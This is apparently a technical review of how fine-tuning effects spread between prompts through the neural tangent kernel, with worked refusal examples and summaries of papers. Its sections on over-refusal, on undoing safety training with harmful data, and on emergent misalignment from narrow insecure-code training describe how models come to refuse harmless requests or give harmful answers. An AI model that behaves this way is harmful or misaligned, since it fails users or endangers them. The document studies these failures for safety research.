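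If this holds widely, it complicates the probe experiment, because GPT models wrote both the rephrasings and the unrelated sentences. A rephrasing's curve may partly reflect who wrote it, not just how close it is in meaning to the trained answer. The order in which the unrelated ChatGPT sentences and the test-set answers began to fall is still consistent with a response's content or form having an effect, but it doesn't show how much authorship contributed. A cleaner design would use the same writer for every type of probe.

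*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) provides further evidence that style spreads easily. It used texts generated by ChatGPT to vary topic, style and facts separately. Models fine-tuned on one domain became strongly biased towards its topics and style, but they learned its facts slowly and needed considerable capacity to do so. We might expect this from the kernel, because nearly every example in a dataset can push towards the same style, while only a few contain any particular fact. Even weak couplings between examples can therefore add up to a large change in style.

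### Training on one made-up fact

You can isolate the effect of a single example by starting from the same model each time, training it on that example alone, and measuring the loss on all the others. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, did this for an image classifier and for Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Their study is early and fairly small, but it comes closer to the one-example setting than the probe experiment does.

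Matelsky and colleagues first trained an image classifier on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned copies of it on single handwritten digits. Learning one digit helped most with other images of the same digit, and also affected digits that looked similar, such as 2 and 9. The influence was roughly symmetric, so a noisy image affected a clean one about as much as the clean image affected the noisy one. They regard this as a defect, since a good learner should rely less on bad data. But the symmetry is unavoidable for one small step of plain gradient descent, because the kernel couples two examples equally in both directions.

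The Phi-3 experiment used invented words so that the model could not already know the facts. In one training text, a klarbu is a pimjon and all pimjons have a greev. A copy of the model was fine-tuned for one pass on each text, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the change in loss per token was measured on related statements. The whole experiment was repeated ten times with different invented words.

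Neither the probability of "a klarbu has a greev" nor that of its negation changed much, although the first should have risen and the second fallen. After training on the statements that A causes B and B causes Z, the model was no more likely to state that A causes Z than that Z causes A. Training on the statement that A belongs to the set B did not teach it which of the two was the set. The results depended heavily on the particular invented words and only weakly on what the statements meant. Given the same information in the prompt instead, Phi-3 got the causal direction right and did better, though not perfectly, on sets.

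Some of this failure follows from the size of the step. Suppose we train on "A is bigger than B" and then on "B is bigger than C". To first order, the effect on "A is bigger than C" is just the *sum* of the separate effects of the two steps:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{AC} = -\eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{AC} \cdot \left( \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{AB} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{BC} \right) + O(\eta^2).$$

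No first-order term depends on both premises together. To first order, the conclusion can gain probability only if training on at least one premise alone would raise it, and any effect of combining the two must come from terms of order $\eta^2$ or higher. When Matelsky and colleagues put both comparisons into one training text, the model did somewhat better. This also fits the account, because the model then predicts the second comparison with the first in its context, so the gradient can depend on both.

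Their symmetry results for Phi-3 are harder to interpret. The paper describes the model's influences as "generally asymmetrical", but elsewhere says that training on an asymmetric concept produced symmetric influences. Fine-tuning did give less asymmetry than prompting for every set of statements. First-order theory would predict full symmetry for fine-tuning if they also averaged the training loss over tokens. An optimiser that rescales the gradient, or a step that is too large, could produce the remaining asymmetry even if the kernel did not change.

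The experiment gives a good reason not to assume that a single training step on a statement also teaches the model what follows from it. But tiny updates to one small model from 2024 are far too little evidence for their conclusion that popular models can't generalise or perform logic in the way they appear to.

### What the kernel treats as similar

These experiments show which texts affected each other, but not which properties of the texts caused the coupling. To investigate this, we can look for patterns in the kernel across many inputs. For one output token, the couplings between $N$ inputs form an $N \times N$ matrix. An *eigenvector* $v$ of this matrix assigns a number to each input. If we push the token's logit on every input in proportion to these numbers, the logits on the same inputs move in the same proportions, scaled by $\eta$ times the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the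 largest eigenvalues are therefore the patterns that training can change most easily. For example, if one of them gave high numbers to all questions and low numbers to all statements, a push on one question would tend to spread to other questions.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether these top patterns match properties that people can recognise. The first test used a small network that had learned to add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 10 gives 1. Researchers already knew that such a network represents the numbers as waves of different frequencies and combines them into waves that depend on the sum. The largest eigenvalues fell into two clear groups of 56. The eigenvectors in the first group matched the waves for the two separate numbers. Those in the second contained the waves for the sum, with an overlap of 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared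 with about 1.8 for random vectors.

The waves for the separate numbers existed before training and follow from how the network receives its inputs and from the regular structure of the dataset. The waves for the sum appeared during training, and their match with the kernel improved fastest around the time the network began to solve problems it had not trained on. The kernel therefore reflects the network's design as well as what it learned, so a clear pattern in the kernel isn't necessarily learned.

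Lin then repeated the test with a one-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use. It learned only a few frequencies, which varied between training runs. In the run Lin analyses in detail, it learned two, and the top patterns in several parts of the network matched the corresponding waves almost perfectly, with overlaps of at least 3.86 out of 4.

The last setting was Gemma-3-270M, a real but very small language model. Lin collected 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and labelled each by the grammar of the next word, such as noun, verb, plural or past tense. Repeatedly multiplying the kernel by a vector is enough to approximate its top eigenvectors, and each multiplication takes only two passes through the gradients, $Kv = J(J^\top v)$, without storing the kernel. Lin found 25 of these eigenvectors for each of the model's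 18 layers, using only one parameter matrix per layer.

As a baseline, Lin used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the model's internal activations. For each grammatical property, Lin used half the passages to pick each method's best pattern and the other half to test it. The score is the probability that the pattern ranks a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

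| Property of the next word | Best eNTK pattern | Best activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK pattern did better on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. The margins are mostly modest, but this is good evidence that the kernel contains grammatical structure. Lin calls the results correlational. Nobody changed one of these patterns to check whether the model's behaviour also changed, or trained on one noun passage to see whether the effect spread to other noun passages.

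All 14 properties are also grammatical, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the kernel depends on meaning. "A klarbu has a greev" and "a klarbu does not have a greev" contradict each other, but they share most of their words and both end with a noun after "a". A kernel organised mainly by grammar would couple them strongly, so a step on one would also make the other more likely. This fits the weak dependence on meaning in Phi-3, though Phi-3 is a different model and Matelsky and colleagues didn't measure its kernel. To separate grammar from meaning, you could take one step on a sentence and compare the effect on its negation, which has similar words but the opposite meaning, with the effect on a paraphrase that has different words but the same meaning.

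## When a lesson learned on one prompt carries over to others

A refusal learned on one prompt can make the model safer on a second prompt, make it less helpful there, or hardly affect it. In the formula of Huang and colleagues, the score on an evaluation prompt $o$ rises to first order if

$$\sum_m \sum_{y_{<m}} \pi_m^{<}(y_{<m}) \; \pi_m^+\pi_m^- \; c_m^\top \Delta z_{o,m} > 0.$$

For the answers to improve, the logit shift that the kernel carries over from the training example has to point along the contrast vector $c_m$, on a weighted average over the answer's positions. The kernel depends on both prompts, but the contrast vector depends only on the evaluation prompt, the model's answers to it and the standard by which we judge them. So a strong coupling means that the step will change the answers to the evaluation prompt, but not necessarily that it will improve them.

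The table applies this condition to three prompts in the four-token example. The training step is the same as before, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a residual of $(0.8, -0.1, -0.5, -0.2)$ for "Sorry", "I", "Sure" and "Here". On every evaluation prompt, the model starts with probabilities $\pi_o = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2)$ and the kernel is a multiple of the identity.

| Evaluation prompt | Aligned tokens | Coupling | Change in log-odds | Change in $S$ |
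|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar harmful request | "Sorry", "I" | 0.5 | +0.039 | +0.0062 |
| A harmless request that looks harmful | "Sure", "Here" | 0.5 | −0.039 | −0.0062 |
| A harmful request in an unfamiliar format | "Sorry", "I" | 0.05 | +0.004 | +0.0006 |

The weak coupling for the unfamiliar format is an assumption. It is plausible if the model processes a request disguised as a line of code, for example, very differently from a plain question. The developer could compensate by taking ten times as many steps on ordinary refusals. If the residual stayed the same, however, those steps would also lower the log-odds of a helpful answer to the harmless request by about 0.39, taking $S$ there from 0.80 to 0.73. Adding some refusals in the unfamiliar format would probably achieve the same result with less loss of helpfulness.

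A change of language adds another difficulty because refusals begin with different tokens. Suppose the model answers a harmful request in French with "Désolé" ("sorry") 20% of the time and "Voici" ("here is") 80% of the time. It almost never uses either word on the English training prompt, so their entries in the residual are close to zero. With a scalar kernel, the English step therefore has almost no effect on the French answer, however strong the coupling. But if the earlier layers link "Sorry" to "Désolé" and "Sure" to "Voici" with a coupling of 0.2, the two French logits change by +0.016 and −0.010, and $S$ rises by about 0.004. A refusal therefore carries over between languages only if the kernel connects words with the same function as well as prompts with the same meaning.

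### Why models refuse harmless requests

The harmless request in the table shows how *over-refusal* can arise. Its logits shift by $(0.04, -0.005, -0.025, -0.01)$, the same as for the similar harmful request, but "Sure" and "Here" are now the aligned tokens. This reverses the sign of the contrast vector, so $S$ starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.0062 instead of rising by the same amount.

A smaller learning rate doesn't help here because it reduces the gain on the harmful request and the loss on the harmless one by the same factor.

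The obvious remedy is to add harmless look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data, but through the same coupling, these examples also weaken refusal of the harmful request. If we train on the harmless request with "Sure" as the target, the residual is $(-0.1, -0.1, 0.4, -0.2)$. With a coupling of 0.5, this step lowers the log-odds of refusing the harmful request by 0.0175, almost half of what the refusal example added. The model can more easily learn to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones if prompts of the same kind couple more strongly with each other than with prompts of the other kind.

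Lu and colleagues measured this coupling for the first token of the answer, using only the most likely tokens and part of the model's parameters. They estimated the kernel one column at a time. For each column, they moved the parameters slightly in the direction that raises one token's logit on one prompt, then recorded how the logits changed on another. They divided the Frobenius norm of the resulting kernel by the norm for the evaluation prompt paired with itself. With 25 prompts of each kind, the average coupling between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes was high from the start of safety training and stayed fairly stable throughout.

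This fits the account well, although a norm measures only the size of the coupling, not its direction. The toxic prompts and the look-alikes both came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, whereas the ordinary prompts came from a general instruction dataset. Some of the strong coupling may therefore reflect how the XSTest prompts were written. Oddly, look-alikes coupled more strongly with ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts did with each other. Lu and colleagues suggest imperfections from pretraining as a possible cause.

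The proposed remedy, DCR, adds a short training stage before the model learns to refuse. It uses 250 look-alikes and 500 toxic prompts, without any answers. At a middle layer, a contrastive loss pushes activations for the two kinds of prompt apart and pulls activations for the same kind together. All later layers stay frozen. This stage takes under a minute of GPU time, and ordinary safety training follows. After the contrastive stage, the measured coupling between toxic prompts and look-alikes was much lower, while the other couplings changed only a little.

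The table compares DCR with standard safety training, and with standard training on data that also includes look-alikes with helpful answers. OR-Bench and PHTest are benchmarks of harmless prompts that look harmful, and no training prompts came from either. "Safe" is how often a safety classifier accepted the model's responses to 938 toxic prompts. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answers to the standard model's on a general benchmark.

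| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | standard | 72% | 75% | 72% | 50.0% |
| | with look-alikes | 69% | 75% | 77% | 50.1% |
| | DCR | 83% | 86% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 34% | 80% | 95% | 50.0% |
| | with look-alikes | 53% | 83% | 95% | 49.9% |
| | DCR | 71% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | standard | 59% | 85% | 93% | 50.0% |
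| | with look-alikes | 59% | 85% | 91% | 49.7% |
| | DCR | 85% | 90% | 91% | 46.0% |

DCR clearly reduced over-refusal, but it also made the two larger models' answers somewhat worse. Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions also fell from 56% to 51%. The OR-Bench figure for the smallest model is uncertain because the paper gives 83% in its main results and 93% for the same setting in its ablations. Adding look-alikes to the ordinary training data helped much less than DCR, as we would expect if the two lessons interfere.

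These results don't prove that DCR works by weakening the kernel. The contrastive stage also trains the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which could help in other ways. SCANS, which adjusts the model's activations while it answers and leaves its parameters unchanged, did about as well as DCR on both benchmarks with Llama, though its safety score was slightly lower at 88%. A useful control would be to run the contrastive stage with shuffled prompt labels.

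Lu and colleagues also try to prove that pushing the activations apart limits the kernel's norm, but one step doesn't follow. They show that a quantity is at most $B$ and that $B$ is at least $C$, then conclude that the quantity is at most $C$. The support for DCR therefore comes from the measurements.

Some informal evidence suggests that values interfere in a similar way. *The Neural Tangent Kernel of Alignment* (2025), a community article, describes preference training on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two opposed answer styles, one appealing to universal human rights and the other to cultural context. Training the model to favour the universalist answers on questions about rights shifted its preference by 3.04 units of log-probability on those questions and by 1.4 to 1.6 units on questions about the family, justice and economics. Training the opposite preference on family questions then undid 0.55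 units of the shift on rights.

The article computes no kernel and gives no error bars. The shifts on the untrained topics were also very similar in size, which could mean that the model learned the typical wording of each style, such as "violates" or "culturally constructed", rather than a general value. The carry-over was useful only if the developer wanted the same answer in both domains.

### Restoring safety with one example

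If harmful requests couple strongly with each other, a very small amount of safety data might change a model's behavior on many of them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) started with models that already refused most harmful requests and made them less safe by training on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then trained each model on a single refusal. The prompt was "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the answer was two short sentences beginning with "Sorry".

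| Model | Harmful answers originally | After harmful training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The percentages for the open models come from 330 harmful instructions that did not appear in training. The GPT-4.1 repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer. The repair worked equally well on open models that had been trained on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100.

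"One shot" here refers to the single example in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained on it for ten passes, which presumably means ten gradient steps, each starting from new parameters with a new residual and a new kernel. After training, Llama-3.1 gave no harmful answers out of 330, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Its overall log-odds of a safe answer therefore rose from about −3.1 to at least 4.7. The average rise of nearly 0.8 per step is about twenty times the change in the four-token example. A first-order formula can't be expected to predict the size of the change accurately for steps this large, though it may still predict the direction.

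The account explains the speed simply. After harmful training, the model gives the refusal a very low probability, so the residual at the first token is close to its maximum. If the kernel that spread the effect of 100 harmful answers to hundreds of other requests is still roughly in place, it will spread the refusal too.

Zhang and colleagues instead credit the structure of the gradient. They arranged the gradient of the refusal example as a matrix for each layer and found it was close to *low-rank*, meaning a few directions account for most of it. The top 20 directions contained between 86% and 95% of the squared gradient, depending on the model. These directions also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over all 256 of their refusals. For the example with the greatest overlap, the similarity was between 0.85 and 0.94, where 1 means identical directions.

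A low-rank gradient alone doesn't explain much, because any short text would produce one. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one rank-one term per token, so a text of 40 tokens can't produce a rank above 40. To show that safety is special, we would need to compare the refusal with an equally short answer about something else. The overlap with other refusals is better evidence, but the measure used ignores signs, so a refusal's gradient and its exact negative would also score 1. The paper states that the main directions are nearly opposite to those of the harmful gradients. That would be closer to what the formula requires, but the paper gives no measurement of it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, another empirical study of fine-tuning, disputes the idea that safety has its own subspace.

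The result depended on the example. On the spoiled Llama-2 model, training on a refusal of a general request cut the rate of harmful answers to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but the rate was 16.4% after training on a refusal to write malware and 15.2% after one to give personal financial advice. This fits the idea that a general request couples with more kinds of harmful request than a specialised one does. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure those couplings, and the examples also had different answers, so the wording of the refusal may have contributed.

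The repair also worked on models that had learned to open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. For Llama-3.1, it reduced harmful answers from 96.4% to 0.0%. The first token can't fully explain this result, because the spoiled model already began with a refusal. The answer in the repair example stops after two sentences, so training on it may have raised the probability of stopping where the spoiled model would have continued.

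One of their experiments comes closer to a single step. They kept only the top directions of the refusal gradient and subtracted them from the parameters once, scaled by the learning rate and a coefficient $\alpha$. Twenty directions were enough to restore safety. With $\alpha$ below 0.8 many harmful answers remained, and with $\alpha$ above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests too. We'd expect this from an update that pushes both kinds of prompt towards refusal. The paper doesn't make clear what learning rate it used, so it's hard to compare this edit with a normal training step.

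We don't know whether the ten-step repair increased over-refusal. Performance on database queries, school mathematics, dialogue summaries and general knowledge hardly changed, but few of those prompts look harmful. The formula suggests that over-refusal would increase most on harmless questions that look harmful, like "How to kill a python process", which the study didn't include. The study also doesn't show that one example can teach safety from scratch, since all five models had extensive safety training before they were made unsafe. Trying the same ten steps on a base model would test this.

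### How much change outside the training data is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, a developer cannot change a model's answers on a few prompts while leaving all others alone, even though the model has billions of parameters to adjust. They define the *spillover* as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen evaluation distribution, which can be any set of inputs outside the training data.

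With one training example and one output number, the idea needs only a little algebra. Suppose we want to change the output on the training input by $r$, and the model is approximately linear in its parameters. Gradient descent makes the smallest parameter change that achieves this, which lies along the gradient of the output at the training input. The output on another input $x$ then changes by $r \, K(x,u)/K(u,u)$, so

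$$\text{spillover} = \frac{r^2}{2} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \left( \frac{K(x,u)}{K(u,u)} \right)^2 \right].$$

If every evaluation input couples with the training input half as strongly as the training input couples with itself, each evaluation output changes half as much as the training output. The learning rate doesn't appear in the expression, so a smaller one takes more steps to reach the same $r$, with the same side effects once it gets there.

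For several training examples, Awasthi and colleagues replace the single coupling with a quantity that they call *tangent-space overlap*. Gradient descent initially moves the parameters within the space spanned by the gradients of the outputs on the training examples. For any direction $v$ in this space, we can ask how much the outputs on the evaluation inputs would change if the parameters moved along $v$. The overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction with the *smallest* effect:

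$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \|J_x v\|^2}{\|v\|^2},$$

where $J_x$ is the Jacobian of the outputs on input $x$ before fine-tuning. If $\gamma$ is above zero, no direction that fits the training examples leaves the evaluation outputs alone. The theorem then gives a lower bound,

$$\text{spillover} \; \geq \; C \left( \frac{\gamma \, \|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}} \right)^2,$$

where $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on the training examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of their combined Jacobian and $C$ is a constant. (The paper also allows the model's outputs to be rescaled, which changes the bound by a constant factor.)

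The proof assumes a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent that continues until the model fits the training examples exactly. It also assumes that there are far fewer training outputs than parameters, that the gradients of those outputs are linearly independent, and that the Jacobians change slowly near the starting parameters. The initial errors must be small enough that the parameters hardly move during training, a condition called *lazy* training. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, under which they never reach a one-hot target exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

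The bound also weakens as the training set grows. More examples make it more likely that at least one combination of their gradients has almost no effect on the evaluation inputs, and $\gamma$ depends only on that combination. A large fine-tuning set could therefore cause a lot of spillover even if the bound is close to zero.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks with artificial data. They drew the training and evaluation inputs from two six-dimensional subspaces and varied how many directions the subspaces shared. Spillover rose with the number of shared directions. In a network with one attention layer, penalising parameter movement reduced it greatly, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped heavily. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly finds that fine-tuning runs with comparable parameter movement can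 differ widely in how well the model generalises.

In another test, the evaluation inputs were spread out more widely, which moved them further from the training inputs, and spillover increased. Distance alone therefore doesn't make an input safe from spillover. This isn't surprising, at least in a linear model, because the same change in parameters changes the output more when the input is larger. We can learn little from this test about whether a question about gardening is "far" from one about explosives.

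One way to prevent spillover would be to remove from each update the part that affects the evaluation outputs. Awasthi and colleagues say that reliable fine-tuning may need such methods. But Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that even if an update starts out orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety, this separation collapses during gradient descent, because alignment depends on a few directions in which the loss surface is sharply curved. If that is correct, checking the inner product of the gradients once before training isn't enough.

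### Narrow bad data, broad bad behaviour

In *emergent misalignment*, the training text and the bad behaviour seem unrelated. For example, training on insecure code leads to harmful answers on other topics. Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of harmful answers, and a step on insecure code raises $S$ if the kernel maps the residuals at the code tokens to a change in the outputs on an unrelated question that favours harmful answers.

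As with writing style, very weak couplings could add up to a large change if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and each of 6,000 training examples raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.001. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 6 and the rate reaches about 29%. If each example were equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by 0.001, the log-odds would typically change by less than 0.1 in total, and the rate would stay close to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real residuals shrink as the model learns the data. Still, the calculation shows how a dataset could change behaviour substantially even if no single example has a noticeable effect.

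It is harder to explain why the effects should all point towards *harmful* answers. Awasthi and colleagues suggest their theorem as a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment, and say that it needs more detailed testing in real language models. But the bound concerns only the size of the change, so it would hold equally well if training on insecure code made a model answer personal questions in Python, or made it unusually polite. Awasthi and colleagues also mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then took on a broader nineteenth-century persona. The bound doesn't explain why that model's answers changed in that particular direction either.

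A common guess is that insecure code and harmful advice share something, such as a writer who doesn't care about the reader's interests, and that the model learned this connection in pretraining. In the kernel account, their gradients would then share a component. The gradient comparison by Reddy and colleagues gives this some support, which is clear for Mistral but weak for Qwen.

However, this is an explanation after the fact. The gradients and answers came from models that were already misaligned, so the similarity could partly be a result of the training it is supposed to explain. The account as a whole has the same problem. Whether or not a dataset causes broad misalignment, we can say afterwards that its gradients pointed in a direction that produced that result. To first order, this is true of any small step, whatever the data. Huang and colleagues derive predictions about emergent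 misalignment, but these concern how it reverses and returns under later training, not why it first appears.

A real prediction would have to be made from the original model. Before any fine-tuning, one could take a few dozen narrow datasets, some of them harmless, and compute the inner product between each dataset's gradient and $\nabla_\theta S$. The original model rarely gives harmful answers, so some would probably have to come from another model. One could then fine-tune on each dataset and check whether the inner products had ranked the datasets correctly. The ranking should also be more accurate than one from a simpler method, such as asking a language model how malicious each dataset looks, because otherwise the kernel would add little to common sense.

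Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment provide a weaker test. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, spring 2025) compared seven methods that use a limited amount of alignment data to stop the effects of narrow training from spreading. Mixing this data into the training set wasn't enough. Penalizing changes to the model's output distribution on the alignment data worked better than more sophisticated methods, though there was a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and staying aligned.

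Mixing in alignment data might fail because a model that is still aligned already predicts aligned answers fairly well, so their residuals are small and give little protection until some damage has occurred. Even then, the data protects other prompts only as far as the kernel couples them with it. Much of this also applies to the penalty. In one common form, its residual is the original model's distribution minus the current one, which is exactly zero at the start. The penalty does have the advantage of targeting a full distribution instead of a single token, so it doesn't push the model to change answers that were already fine. That may be why it worked better, but we couldn't have predicted from the formula alone how much better it would work, or whether the advantage would last a whole training run.

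## When the linear account holds for a real language model

The explanations of refusals, over-refusal and emergent misalignment all use the kernel. Some assume only that the linear approximation is accurate for one step, but others assume that the kernel stays roughly the same for thousands of steps, which is much less certain.

### Three assumptions about the kernel

The formula for $\Delta S$, the symmetry between two examples, and the split into driving and rebound forces assume only that the single step is small enough for the first-order terms to dominate. The kernel may be completely different at the next step, as long as we recompute it.

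The assumption that the kernel stays fixed throughout fine-tuning is much stronger. If the kernel did stay fixed, we could compute it once from the original model and predict the outcome of the whole run. Awasthi and colleagues need something close to this assumption for their lower bound on spillover. *LARK* (2026), a method for choosing which reasoning traces to train a model on, also assumes a stable kernel to justify one of its conditions.

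A weaker assumption is that the couplings stay in proportion to each other. Suppose a refusal example has a coupling of 0.5 with another harmful request and 0.25 with a harmless look-alike, and both double during training. The kernel has changed, but the effect is the same as doubling the learning rate, and the refusal still spreads half as strongly to the look-alike as to the other harmful request. Huang and colleagues make this assumption when they apply their formula to many steps.

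Ren makes an even weaker assumption, that the *ranking* of the couplings stays fairly stable. A stable ranking isn't enough to predict how much over-refusal a run will cause. If the two couplings change from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.45, their ranking is the same, but the refusal now spreads to the look-alike almost twice as fast.

### The error in one step

The next term in the Taylor expansion shows what the first-order formula leaves out:

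$$\Delta z_{o,i} = \nabla_\theta z_{o,i} \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \Delta\theta^\top H_{o,i} \, \Delta\theta + \dots$$

The matrix $H_{o,i}$ contains the second derivatives of the logit, so it measures how quickly the logit's gradient changes as the parameters move. Since $\Delta\theta$ is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, halving $\eta$ halves the first term and quarters the second.

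Ren argues that the omitted terms are small because the residual can't be large and the gradients stay bounded in stable training, particularly if developers clip them. These bounds limit the length of the step, but the error also depends on the curvature $H$. If alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions, as Springer and colleagues claim, the formula could be less accurate for alignment than for other behaviour. Ren acknowledges that higher-order terms can matter over a long run.

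The softmax function adds a second error, even if the logits change exactly as predicted. The exact change in a token's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log \pi_{o,i} = \Delta z_{o,i} - \log \sum_j \pi_{o,j} e^{\Delta z_{o,j}} = \Delta z_{o,i} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}[\Delta z_o] - \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_o}(\Delta z_o) - \dots$$

The first-order formula omits the variance term. In the one-token example with the second harmful request, the formula gives an increase of 0.0535 for "Sorry", and the variance term is only 0.0002. With a step ten times as large, these would be 0.535 and 0.019, so the error from omitting the variance term would still be fairly small.

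You can measure the total second-order error without computing second derivatives by taking the step with learning rate $\eta$, returning to the original parameters, and taking it again with $\eta/2$. If the half step produces half the change of the full step, the linear formula is accurate. Otherwise, the full-step change minus twice the half-step change is about half of the second-order term.

### Long completions

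Suppose a step raises the log-probability of every token in a 300-token answer by 0.01. The formula may be very accurate for each token, but the answer's log-probability rises by 3, so the answer becomes about 20 times as likely. A first-order expansion of the *probability* would give a factor of only 4.

We can avoid this mistake by adding up the log-probabilities and then exponentiating. But the errors in the log-probabilities also add up. If the formula is off by 0.0005 in the same direction at each of 300 tokens, the total error is 0.15, and the predicted probability of the answer is wrong by about 16%.

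The alignment score is less vulnerable than the probability of one particular text. At each position, the first-order changes in log-probability average to zero over the tokens the model might produce:

$$\sum_i \pi_{o,i} \, \Delta \log \pi_{o,i} = 0.$$

Increases and decreases therefore partly cancel in answers that the model samples itself. If the change per token has a standard deviation of 0.01, the total over 300 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A total of 3 is plausible only for an answer chosen in advance, such as the training completion or one of Ren and Sutherland's probe responses.

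Tokens that come after the outcome is settled can't change $S$, so they add no error to the prediction of $S$. For example, a long explanation after a refusal can make the probability of that exact text hard to predict, but it doesn't make the refusal rate any harder to predict.

A long *training* completion causes a different problem if the software sums the loss over tokens, because more tokens then usually produce a larger step at the same learning rate.

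### Whole runs on small models

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether a linear approximation could describe complete fine-tuning runs. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. To classify a film review, for example, they added a short sentence with a gap and compared the logits of words like "great" and "terrible". They repeated each task with five random training sets.

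Malladi and colleagues built a classifier from the original model's kernel and counted it as a success if it did at least 90% as well as fine-tuning. They also evaluated a linearised model, the first-order expansion around the original parameters, at the fine-tuned parameters and checked whether it recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. They then compared the kernel before and after training. The kernel classifier succeeded consistently on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those also consistently passed the other two tests.

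How closely the kernel classifier matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. With 16 examples per class and plain gradient descent, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy on one sentiment task and the kernel classifier reached 88.3%. On a question-classification task where the prompt was just a colon, they reached 80.3% and 56.0%. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the prompt with a new output layer, the gap grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3.

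This makes sense because a good prompt turns the task into one that the model can nearly do already, so the residuals are small and the parameters hardly move. Malladi and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks. The linear account might therefore work better for a model that already refuses some harmful requests than for one that always complies, which has a much larger residual at the first token of a refusal.

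Malladi and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, and the thresholds are generous. A linearised model can miss almost half of the improvement and still pass. The kernel test allows an average relative distance of up to 2, so an entry could double and still count as fixed. The researchers urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. On a news classification task, the kernel classifier worked, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser was not close to linear. They suggest that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large for training to stay close to linear, which is a concern because developers usually choose learning rates for accuracy.

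Failure of the linear account over a whole training run is weak evidence against the one-step formula, because the error is much smaller relative to the first-order change after a single step. For example, if the second-order error is half as large as the first-order change after 100 equal steps in the same direction, it is 0.5% as large after one step.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep training close to linear by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters. For squared-error loss and gradient descent, they prove that the distance from $\theta_0$ after training for a time $t$ is at most proportional to $(1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. This expression levels off at $1/\lambda$, whereas without the penalty the bound grows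 in proportion to $t$. They also bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models, but this bound keeps growing with training time even if the penalty is strong.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base with low-rank adapters. The table shows results for CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, which tests whether they express a positive opinion. "Distance" is how far the parameters moved, and "gap" is the difference between the two models' outputs.

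| $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance | gap | accuracy | SST-2: distance | gap | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A moderate penalty brought the models closer together with little loss of accuracy. But on SST-2, removing the penalty gave a smaller gap than $\lambda = 0.1$, even though the parameters moved much further. We can't judge how linear a run was just from the distance the parameters moved.

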